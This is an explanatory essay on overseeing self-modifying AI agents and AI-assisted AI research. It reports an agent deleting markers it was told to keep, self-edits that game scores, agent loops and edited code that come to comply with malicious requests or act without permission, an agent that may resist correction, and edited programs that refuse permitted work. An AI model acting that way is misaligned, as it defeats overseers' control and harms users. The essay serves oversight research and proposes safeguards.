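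The agent did gain one advantage from editing itself. On SWE-bench, 49% of its attempts produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the first version did all the editing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a system can get better at improving agents, because they compared the evolved meta agents with the original on a new task.

In a separate experiment, Rong He had a small model, Qwen3-4B, revise its own written instructions after seeing one of its wrong answers and the correct one. It then got that question right in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance, so here the feedback did guide the change. But on a set of 180 questions, the average revision fixed about 10 of the 37 wrong answers and spoiled about 44 of the 143 right ones, lowering the score by 19 percentage points. More than half of the spoiled answers failed because of their form, such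 as running out of space or leaving out the required answer line. In a second study, where the model couldn't change the format rules, revising sound instructions lowered the score by at most one point on average, although other parts of the design had changed too.

The model could also misdiagnose a failure. When Rong He planted an instruction to write numbers as words, the model answered "five" where the grader required "5". In six of 12 diagnoses, it wrongly concluded that it had not followed the instruction. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two strengthened the bad instruction. An overseer should therefore count what a change breaks as well as what it repairs, using tasks the editor has not seen.

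### Why failures persist and how agents recover

A change can also be sound when the agent makes it and become unsafe later. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models repeatedly edit small programs that decide whether an agent has permission to act. The original program checked permission before every action. To save money, an edited version might store the answer and check again only when the user's access token changed. This passed every test. After four rounds, the researchers introduced permissions that depend on someone else's. If that person loses access, the user does too, but the user's token stays the same, so the edited program keeps acting without permission.

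Twenty-two of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited became unsafe under the new rules, while the original program still worked correctly. The programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had edited tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those that Qwen3 Coder had edited stayed correct.

The researchers then ran 48 longer searches, some using the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and updating the archive. When the system used old scores to choose which program to run, 22 searches ended with an unsafe program after 100 rounds, even though each of those archives also contained a correct program that the old scores ranked lower. When the system retested the archive under the new rules, it chose a program that was correct by the updated tests in all 48 searches. Six of those 48 programs still acted without permission in a separate set of tests with new combinations of events.

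Failures could persist even when the rules had not changed. In 14 of 84 comparisons, the current program was unsafe and both proposed replacements also failed the tests. A system that kept the current program whenever it rejected the replacements went on running code that had already failed the tests. Restoring the original program ended the unsafe behaviour in all 14 cases.

Editors were also more likely to repair an unsafe program if they started again from the original. The researchers took 42 programs that had become unsafe and gave the editors six rounds to repair them. When the editors worked on the unsafe program, 14 were still unsafe afterward, compared with one when they worked from the original. This advantage varied between models and was largest for Qwen. The unsafe program already contained the mistaken shortcut, which may have made the mistake harder to remove. Editors that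 started again from the original could still improve it. With full testing, the final programs were correct and cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of the tests.

### Risks from the loop and risks from the model

An overseer can separate the risk already in the model from the risk added by the self-modification loop by running the same model with and without the loop. SE-Agent complied fully with 0.6% of the malicious requests before it had any notes, so nearly all of its later compliance came from the loop. Shao and colleagues found that AFlow, a system that rearranges the steps an agent follows, produced harmful code for 54.4% of malicious requests before it had changed anything and for 83.1% after 20 rounds, so most of that risk was already in the model.

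AFlow settled on ordinary quality-control steps that looked harmless. The model made three attempts, and another step combined them, usually preferring the most detailed. This turned the model's inconsistent refusals into near-constant compliance. The model refused 36.3% of requests at the start. If the attempts were independent and the system refused only when all three did, it would refuse 0.363³, or about 5%, of requests. The measured rate was 5.6%.

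Other risks arise even without a loop. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked models to turn them into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of the time, although an explicit instruction to check for safety raised this to 69%. A loop makes this weakness more harmful because the agent keeps the bad tool and uses it again. In a related test, eight models made a tool for one task and reused it on a second where security mattered, and on average they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In some cases the tool was faulty, and in others the models used a sound tool without the checks that the new task required.

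A better model would reduce many of these risks, but it would not fix a system that relies on outdated scores or keeps running a program it has rejected. Those faults are in the rules around the model, and people can correct them without retraining the model.

### The safeguards and their admitted limits

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran every version in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and set strict time limits. They allowed the system to change only its own Python code, and monitored its scores and edits. They saw no sign of malicious behaviour in the main experiments, but no person approved individual changes before the system tested and stored them. The researchers acknowledge that larger versions could be unsafe, and they warn on the code's release page that the code "may still behave destructively" because of limits in the models' capability or alignment.

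Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used similar restrictions, withheld the final test tasks from the agents, and published their logs. They note that withholding those tasks does not stop an agent from gaming the scores it trains on. They also expect such safeguards to work less well as systems become more capable, because the systems may change faster than people can audit them.

Shao and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent log of every self-modification, marking versions known to be safe, testing each changed part before use, and requiring human review of any attempt to change an agent's basic goals or safety rules. They did not test the full set, and the simpler remedies they tried, mostly added instructions, only partly restored safety. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested their remedies more thoroughly, but on small permission programs that were correct at the start, with rules written by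 people and tests assumed to be right. Few real agents start from a version shown to be correct, so their overseers may have no equally safe version to return to.

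## Deciding whether to accept a self-modification

The test for accepting a self-modification matters because a bad change can be hard to undo. An overseer could demand a mathematical proof that the change helps, rely on the agent's own judgement, or measure how the changed system performs. Proof is the most reliable option but works for very few changes. Nearly all systems rely on measurement, which lets some bad changes through.

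### Proof and the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, explained how the Gödel machine would prove that a change helps. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms, which are statements that the program takes as true. The axioms describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, the program's surroundings, its goal and its own initial code. The searcher looks for new code together with a proof that:

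expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of keeping the present code and searching further

Utility measures how well the program achieves its goal, for example by adding up its future rewards. The utility of continuing to search includes any better rewrite the searcher might find later, so the program will not settle for a small gain when waiting would be better. Schmidhuber proved that every switch made under this rule is the best choice in that sense, if the axioms are consistent. If they contradicted one another, the searcher could prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite would help. If they were consistent but wrong about the world, the program could still make a harmful change backed by a valid proof.

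Some improvements are easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. The time saved over the machine's lifetime clearly outweighs the time needed to make the change, so the proof doesn't require calculating the exact utility of making the change or of not making it.

Most useful changes to a language-model agent can't be proven to help. Suppose an agent is considering adding an instruction to run the tests before handing in its work. To prove that this helps, it would need axioms describing the tasks users will bring, and it would have to work out from billions of weights how the model will respond to the instruction in each case. Running the model on sample tasks is much easier, but it doesn't prove that the change helps. A better theorem prover would not solve the problem, because it would still lack an accurate description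 of the world to reason from.

There are also limits in principle. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore changes that it cannot prove are improvements. Rice's theorem means that no procedure can answer, for every possible program, a non-trivial question about what that program computes. Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. His reply is fair, and engineers do prove particular properties of particular programs. For example, an overseer may be able to prove that an agent's sandbox blocks access to certain files, even if nobody can prove that the agent's latest edit is useful.

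### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A further difficulty arises when a system changes or replaces the part of itself that reasons. Suppose agent A acts only on what it can prove, and is considering handing over to agent B, which uses the same axioms. Before doing so, A would like to prove that whatever B proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this:

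if a system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can also prove X

Let X be the statement "deleting the backups is safe". If A could prove that X is true whenever B can prove it, then A could prove X without examining the backups. The same reasoning works if X is "1 = 2". So an agent that could prove that its successor's proofs are always correct could prove every statement, true or false, and its own proofs would be worthless. A can sometimes prove this about a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

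Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, studied the Löbian obstacle in agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that an agent cannot even affirm the soundness of its own reasoning before it modifies itself. The paper finds that the problem is much easier if the successor may only think, not act, because the first agent can then accept the successor's particular conclusions without vouching for all of them in advance.

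Researchers have also tried changing the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and presents two that avoid this. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* proposes a consistent and complete theory for agents that reason only about finite things. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact certification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

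A system cannot completely guarantee its own reasoning, but tests can still provide strong evidence that the reasoning is reliable, and people trust competent colleagues without any proof. The limit is therefore less serious for overseers than it may sound. It is still a good reason not to decide whether to accept a successor based only on the system's confidence in it.

### The agent's own judgement

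An agent that cannot prove a change is beneficial might still predict its consequences and decide whether it wants them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that this decision depends on which goals the agent uses to judge the future. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and is supposed to maximise its reward for winning. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its goal with one that gives every situation the top score of 1.

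Suppose that the agent wins 60% of its games now, but would win only 5% after the change because it would no longer care which moves it made. With a score of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, it could judge the change in three ways:

| How the agent judges the future | Value per game if it keeps its goal | Value per game if it replaces its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have then ("hedonistic") | 0.6 | 1 | Replaces the goal |
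| By its present goal, without foreseeing that it will play differently ("ignorant") | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| By its present goal, foreseeing that it will play differently ("realistic") | 0.6 | 0.05 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its original goal, every version it changes itself into will also act optimally by that goal. Its designers don't have to punish self-modification, so the agent remains free to make harmless changes, such as speeding itself up. The theorem assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows what each modification will do. The agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins, since that leaves the goal unchanged.

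A change should be judged by the standards in force before it. If a coding agent proposes a new scoring guide and then uses that guide to evaluate the proposal, it has the same problem as the hedonistic chess player. It would accept a guide that gives every program full marks.

Preserving the original goal doesn't help if that goal is wrong. If Samuel's checkers program had been a realistic agent with the sign of its piece-advantage term reversed, it would have had reason to resist any correction, because a corrected version would lose fewer pieces. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that a realistic agent may turn itself into one that no longer learns, even if its designers meant its goal to develop through learning. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the reward it expects. An overseer who isn't sure they specified the right goal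 therefore needs a system that people can still correct after it has changed itself.

### Whether the changed system can still learn

Correction works only if the system can learn from it. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) worked out when self-modification destroys the ability to learn reliably from a limited number of examples. Their result depends on capacity, which is how many different patterns a family of rules can fit. They measure capacity with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

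One example is a system that sorts points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree 9 have a capacity of 10, meaning they can match any labels on ten different points, even random ones. A perfect fit to ten examples is therefore no evidence that the system will classify an eleventh correctly. If the system may raise the degree whenever this improves its score on the data it has, each edit looks beneficial. But without a limit on the degree, the system eventually fits its data perfectly whether or not it has learned anything.

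Wang and colleagues proved that a self-modifying system keeps a general guarantee of learnability if and only if the full set of rules it could reach through its own edits has bounded capacity. Limiting each version separately is not enough. A version with only one fixed rule has zero capacity, but if the system can replace that rule with any other, the set of reachable rules has unbounded capacity. Similarly, a system that changes its tools, memory and learning method at once needs one cap on everything it can reach by combining these changes.

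They propose an acceptance rule with two conditions. The new version must stay within a family of rules whose capacity is capped in advance, and its error on separate test data must fall by at least:

2ε + τ

Here τ is the real improvement the overseer requires, and ε allows for measurement error. Apart from a constant, set to 1 here for illustration, ε is √((K + log(1/δ)) / n), where K is the capacity cap, n is the number of test cases and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 cases, a cap of 10 and a 5% risk, ε is 3.6 percentage points. If τ is one point, the measured error must fall by τ + 2ε, or 8.2 points. With a cap of 1,000, ε rises to 32 points and hardly any change could pass. Reducing ε to 3.6 points again would take about 770,000 cases.

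The required improvement also limits the number of accepted edits. If the error starts at 30% and the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, a system that must improve by at least one percentage point each time can make at most 20 accepted edits. It may reuse the same test data for all of them if the developers fixed the family and the thresholds before looking at the data. If they adjust either in response to the results, they need fresh data or a method designed for reuse. The guarantee also fails if the system can weaken the acceptance rule, so either the system must be unable to edit the rule, or every edit to the rule must preserve the cap.

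The theorem assumes that test cases and real cases come from the same unchanging source. Its guarantee holds for any data, but large neural networks often learn well without such a guarantee. A system that exceeds the cap therefore loses the guarantee but may still learn. For a language-model agent, the hard part is finding a usable measure of capacity that stays valid when several changes combine, which Wang and colleagues describe as an open problem.

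### The case for testing correctability

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) build a broader argument on this result in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They call a self-modifying agent "teachable" if it can still absorb corrections and apply them generally after any changes it is allowed to make. An agent might lose this ability by discarding concepts it needs to understand a correction, by reducing the influence of feedback on its updates, or by rejecting changes that would make it easier to correct. It could still pass every test of its current behaviour. A realistic agent might resist correction to protect its goal, but it could also stop being teachable without any such motive.

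The experiment offers only weak support. It compared a simple classifier trained up to a fixed limit with one trained beyond it. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. After an identical set of corrections, performance on unseen correction cases improved by 0.50 percentage points in the limited classifier and by 0.44 points in the other. The 0.06-point difference between these improvements is much smaller than the reported variation of 0.3 to 0.4 points. Neither classifier modified itself, so the experiment illustrates at most how longer training could make correction less effective.

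The argument better supports testing for correctability directly. An overseer could give the old and new versions the same 100 corrections, then test both on related cases they have not seen. If the old version applies the corrections in 80% of these cases and the new one in only 40%, the overseer has reason to refuse the change even if it raises the agent's ordinary scores.

Critics could object that hard limits on an agent's actions are safer than relying on its ability to learn. Wang and colleagues reply that such limits are necessary but don't ensure that people can retrain the agent when circumstances change. They accept that keeping the agent easy to correct will reduce its performance, and compare this loss to a car's braking distance. A system that is easy to correct may also be easy to corrupt. Wang and colleagues' proposal to reserve some learning capacity for supervised corrections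 would help only if attackers could not use the same channel.

### How errors accumulate in testing

Ordinary testing needs no proof and no measure of capacity, but chance affects the results. Suppose a developer accepts a change if its score is so much better than the old version's that a useless change would do as well only 5% of the time. If the agent proposes 20 useless changes and the test results are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is:

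1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

A change that really helps can also do harm that the tests don't measure. Suppose each accepted change has a 1% chance of hidden harm, independently of the others. After 100 accepted changes, the chance of at least one harm is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

The table shows how various safeguards affect these figures, each used alone. The detection rates and the stopping point are invented.

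| Safeguard | At least one of 20 useless changes accepted | At least one hidden harm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test at the 5% level | 64% | 63% after 100 changes | – |
| Test at the 1% level | 18% | Unchanged | About 60% more test tasks |
| Test at the 0.25% level | 5% | Unchanged | More than twice as many test tasks |
| Second test at the 5% level, with fresh tasks | 5% | Unchanged | New tasks, and more real improvements rejected |
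| Separate harm test that catches 90% of harmful changes | Unchanged | About 10% after 100 changes | Writing and running the test, and false alarms |
| Drift limit that stops the run after 25 changes | Unchanged | 22% by the time it stops | The other 75 changes, at least for a while |
| Full review after every 20 changes that finds and removes 80% of harms | Unchanged | 18% still present after 100 changes | Five full reviews |

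Stricter thresholds need more data because they make real improvements harder to detect. Suppose a change raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 55%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of accepting it. If each version attempts its own random sample, each needs about 1,230 tasks at a 5% threshold, 2,000 at 1% and 2,650 at 0.25%. The Darwin Gödel Machine used at most about 60 tasks per version for ordinary comparisons. With that many, the chance of detecting this improvement at a 5% threshold would be only about one in seven.

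A second test adds little to the cost of screening out useless changes, since only about one in 20 reaches it. A useless change passes both tests 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), but a real improvement with an 80% chance of passing each test passes both only 64% of the time. The second test has to use fresh tasks, because a change that passed by suiting the original tasks would probably pass them again. Writing those tasks may cost more than running them.

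None of these measures affects the risk of hidden harm per accepted change, because a stricter test of usefulness does not detect harm. They can reduce total harm by keeping out useless changes, each of which would have added risk with no benefit. A separate harm test that catches 90% of harmful changes lowers the risk per accepted change from 1% to about 0.1%. If full reviews then remove 80% of the remaining harms, the chance that any is still present after 100 changes falls to about 2%.

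This last figure depends heavily on independence. If the reviewers and the harm test miss the same kinds of problems, the reviews will remove much less than 80% of the harmful changes that pass the test. Harms may also come in clusters. In the extreme case, either all 100 changes share a flaw that the tests cannot detect, or none of them is harmful. The chance of any harm could then be as low as 1%, but if harm did occur, all 100 changes would be harmful. If an agent chooses its edits to suit the test, useless edits will also pass more than 5% of the time.

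Changes can also interact. Among 100 changes there are 4,950 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing harm together, the chance of at least one harmful pair would be 39%. A full review should therefore test the whole system, including old functions that the latest changes were not meant to affect.

### Limits on total drift

Small losses can add up to a large one, even if every change passes its own test. Suppose an agent answers safely 95% of the time, and the rule allows each change to lower this by up to one percentage point. After 20 changes, the figure could be 75%. If the overseer instead compares each version with the original and allows a total loss of three points, the fourth one-point drop fails. This limit may also block a useful change just because earlier ones have used up the allowance. People then have to decide whether to undo some of those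 changes or adopt a new reference version. If they adopt a new one too readily, the limit has little effect.

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested a limit of this kind on a small language model that repeatedly revised its answers to 189 tasks. It combined four measures of how far the answers had changed into one index, with weights of 0.38 for meaning, 0.29 for statistical distribution, 0.21 for structure and 0.12 for vocabulary. Revision stopped if the index went above about 0.44, quality stopped improving, or one of several other warning signs appeared.

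Quality scores rose from 0.672 to 0.795 on coding tasks, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 on questions that tested truthfulness. On those questions, the drift index averaged 0.354, well below its limit, yet Sahoo and colleagues counted 170 violations of their rules, including 91 fabrications. An overseer who watched only the index would have missed most of these violations, so a drift limit needs to include direct measures of harm as well as of change.

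Sahoo and colleagues suggest stopping after five to seven rounds of revision, since most of the gains come early. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is uncertain because the paper gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%. The model also revised only its answers, not its weights or code, so the study does not show how well this limit would control lasting self-modifications.

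### A procedure for accepting changes

Before a system starts to modify itself, its overseers should choose a reference version, write the tests, and set the thresholds and the limit on total drift. No one whose success depends on the changes passing should write the tests. The system can suggest test cases, but people should decide which to use, keep some of them hidden, and replace those that the system has seen or that have guided its edits. The tests should cover usefulness, harm, and the ability to incorporate corrections.

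The agent must not be able to edit the tests, the thresholds, the log, its own permissions, the reference version, or the means of stopping it and restoring earlier versions. All of these should run or be stored on a separate system, because telling the agent to leave them alone is not enough. The Darwin Gödel Machine deleted markers it had been told to leave alone.

How much a person needs to be involved depends on what a change can affect:

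| Proposed change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Notes or instructions for an agent confined to a sandbox | Automatic tests, with people reading a sample |
| Tools or code that can reach outside systems or private data | Automatic tests, then a person |
| Weights, or the procedure that proposes changes | A person, after a full review |
| Tests, thresholds, permissions, logs or shutdown controls | People only; the agent may make suggestions |

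Overseers can define some routine changes in advance and let them through automatically, as some regulators do for medical software. But notes and instructions still need safety tests, since SE-Agent's own notes alone made it much less safe. Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that human researchers should take part in the whole improvement process, from ideas to experiments. They expect this to be faster and safer than leaving the process to AI.

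For each proposal, the log should record:

- the parent version and the exact edit;
- the agent's stated reason, marked as its own account;
- the versions of the tests, and all the results;
- the total drift from the reference version;
- who or what made the decision, and why.

The log must include rejected proposals so that reviewers can see how many attempts the agent made. An improvement that is significant at the 5% level is fairly good evidence if it came from a single attempt, but poor evidence if it was the only success in 20.

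Overseers should also decide in advance what will trigger a rollback. Reasonable triggers are a serious harm in use, a safety score below the fixed limit, a gap in the log, and any attempt to alter the acceptance test. When one occurs, overseers should stop the agent, then run the current tests on the stored versions, because the version before the fault may have passed only outdated tests. They should restart the agent from a version that passes. If none passes, the agent should stay off until people have repaired one.

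## Overseeing AI systems that help to build their successors

AI systems that help build a new model contribute thousands of pieces of code, data and experimental results before there is a finished model to test. An acceptance test can reject a bad successor, but it may not show which contribution made it bad. Overseers therefore also need to know how much of the work AI is doing, how fast that work is going, and who checks it.

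### What AI does and what people still do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, divides model development into engineering and research. In engineering, the company's Claude models can solve loosely specified problems. In research, they can match or beat skilled people at running a well-defined experiment but are much weaker at choosing goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division at that company, where people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

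| Part of the work | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Writes most of it and looks for faults in proposed changes | Set the goal and review changes |
| Experiments | Sets up, runs and analyses experiments with a clear measure of success | Choose the question and the measure |
| Training runs | Watches for trouble and diagnoses many failures | Decide whether to continue |
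| Research direction | Suggests next steps | Decide which problems matter and which results to trust |
| Release | Runs many of the tests | Make the decision |

AI's abilities vary within these categories. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

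Tasks that call for judgement are harder still. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR staff's tests of several such tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

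### The companies' own figures

Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company considers this figure conservative because its method misses some of Claude's code, and because other software generated some of the lines not attributed to Claude. But an engineer may have designed a change that Claude wrote, so the share of lines doesn't measure how much of the thinking Claude did.

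In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The article reporting this figure also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but 2024 is the clearer comparison because output was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

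It would overstate the gain even if the new code were as good as the old, because coding is only part of the job. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of time that the part used to take, and s is the factor by which it has sped up. If coding took half of a researcher's time and is now eight times as fast, the researcher works 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8, times as fast overall, and would work only twice as fast if coding were instant.

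The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they tend to do more of whatever becomes easier. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* equates a fourfold gain in every activity with staff having no AI but fitting four hours of work into each hour. Redwood thought a gain of this size very unlikely.

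OpenAI's figures from September 2026 measure how much its researchers use agents. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by mid-August, agents in the research division were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, explains that an agent workday is eight hours of running time and that total agent time was below human time until June. The median researcher used about $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

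Running time is a weak measure of achievement, because eight hours spent on a dead end still counts as a full workday. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures. It also says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

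Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September, proposes that developers report AI's share of research, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has tried to measure the first of these, and says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The Chinese site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that the share was below 1% in February and that Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of the tasks measured.

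To get the 26% figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in the work, both copies may do so. People could check for this by rating a random sample of the tasks.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

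The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

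*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave METR internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models. This was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version.

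METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = monthly rise since October 2025 / monthly rise from March 2024 to October 2025

If the index used to rise by 1 point a month and now rises by 1.9, it gains 22.8 points in a year, which would have taken almost two years at the old rate. METR's estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted about equally well.

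Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including unreleased internal models makes a lasting change in the trend more plausible, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anyone who follows only product launches would therefore have seen weaker evidence of acceleration.

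When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic had also gone through a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

Most of the METR team concluded, partly from non-public evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised them. It is uncertain how far this applies to open-ended work.

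METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the estimate of a 1.9-fold increase in the rate, AI alone would then have raised it to about 1.7 times its old level. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that AI let people try many more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

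A doubling of progress would imply a much larger speed-up for researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing and through better methods, so if computing grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally:

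speed of finding methods = √(labour × experimental computing)

If experimental computing stays the same, doubling this speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find, but stresses that it is very uncertain. In informal polls, where people voted with emoji reactions, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

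Faster progress also leaves less time for oversight. If a company starts releasing a new model every 13 weeks instead of every 26, a six-week safety review takes up almost half of the time between releases, up from less than a quarter.

METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered, but readers still have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes METR. The public evidence supports some acceleration fairly well, but the case for a full doubling, and for AI as its main cause, depends much more on what METR saw in private.

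### Whether AI can direct its own research

METR measured people working with AI, so its results don't show how well AI could direct research by itself. Anthropic's evidence on that question is mixed. The company asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, it would prefer the model's suggestion about 42% of the time, so replacing the researcher's choices with the model's would make research worse on average.

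In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) questions what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Each improvement loop needs a signal that separates better from worse, and people currently supply most of those signals by writing tests and choosing problems. Salvaggio also argues that copies of one model share their training and tend to converge on the same ideas. Without varied outside input, they may repeat themselves instead of improving.

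To support this, Salvaggio cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues from July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents worked on two research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. The agents had not used feedback well or recognised when to abandon an approach.

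These are good reasons to doubt that AI can already improve itself without people, but weaker reasons to doubt the acceleration, because AI can speed up research while people still supply the signals. Overseers can apply Salvaggio's question by asking, at each step, who or what decides that a change is an improvement.

### When people cannot review everything

Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. Suppose a team of ten engineers has 80 working hours a day in total, and each engineer can review 250 lines of code an hour. When the team merged 1,000 lines a day, review took four hours. With eight times as much code, it takes 32 hours, or 40% of the team's time, and with 20 times as much it takes all 80. The team then has to slow down, review less carefully, or let AI do some of the reviewing.

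Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change before it joins the codebase. The company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Its existing checks had missed all of these bugs, so the review would have helped, but the figure doesn't show how many false alarms it would have raised.

People also see little of what the agents do. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's live monitor covered more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most urgent reach a human reviewer. If the system ranks a serious case too low, nobody sees it, so people should also read a random sample of the other flagged transcripts.

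When one AI system reviews another's work, the main problem is that the reviewer is less independent of the author. Suppose that a codebase contains 1,000 faults. An independent reviewer that catches 80% of them leaves 200. But if half of the faults come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares with the author, and the reviewer catches none of these and 80% of the rest, 600 remain. Testing the reviewer on ordinary planted bugs would still give a catch rate of 80%, because those bugs don't involve the shared misunderstanding. A reviewer from a different developer would probably help, although models trained on similar text may still make the same mistakes.

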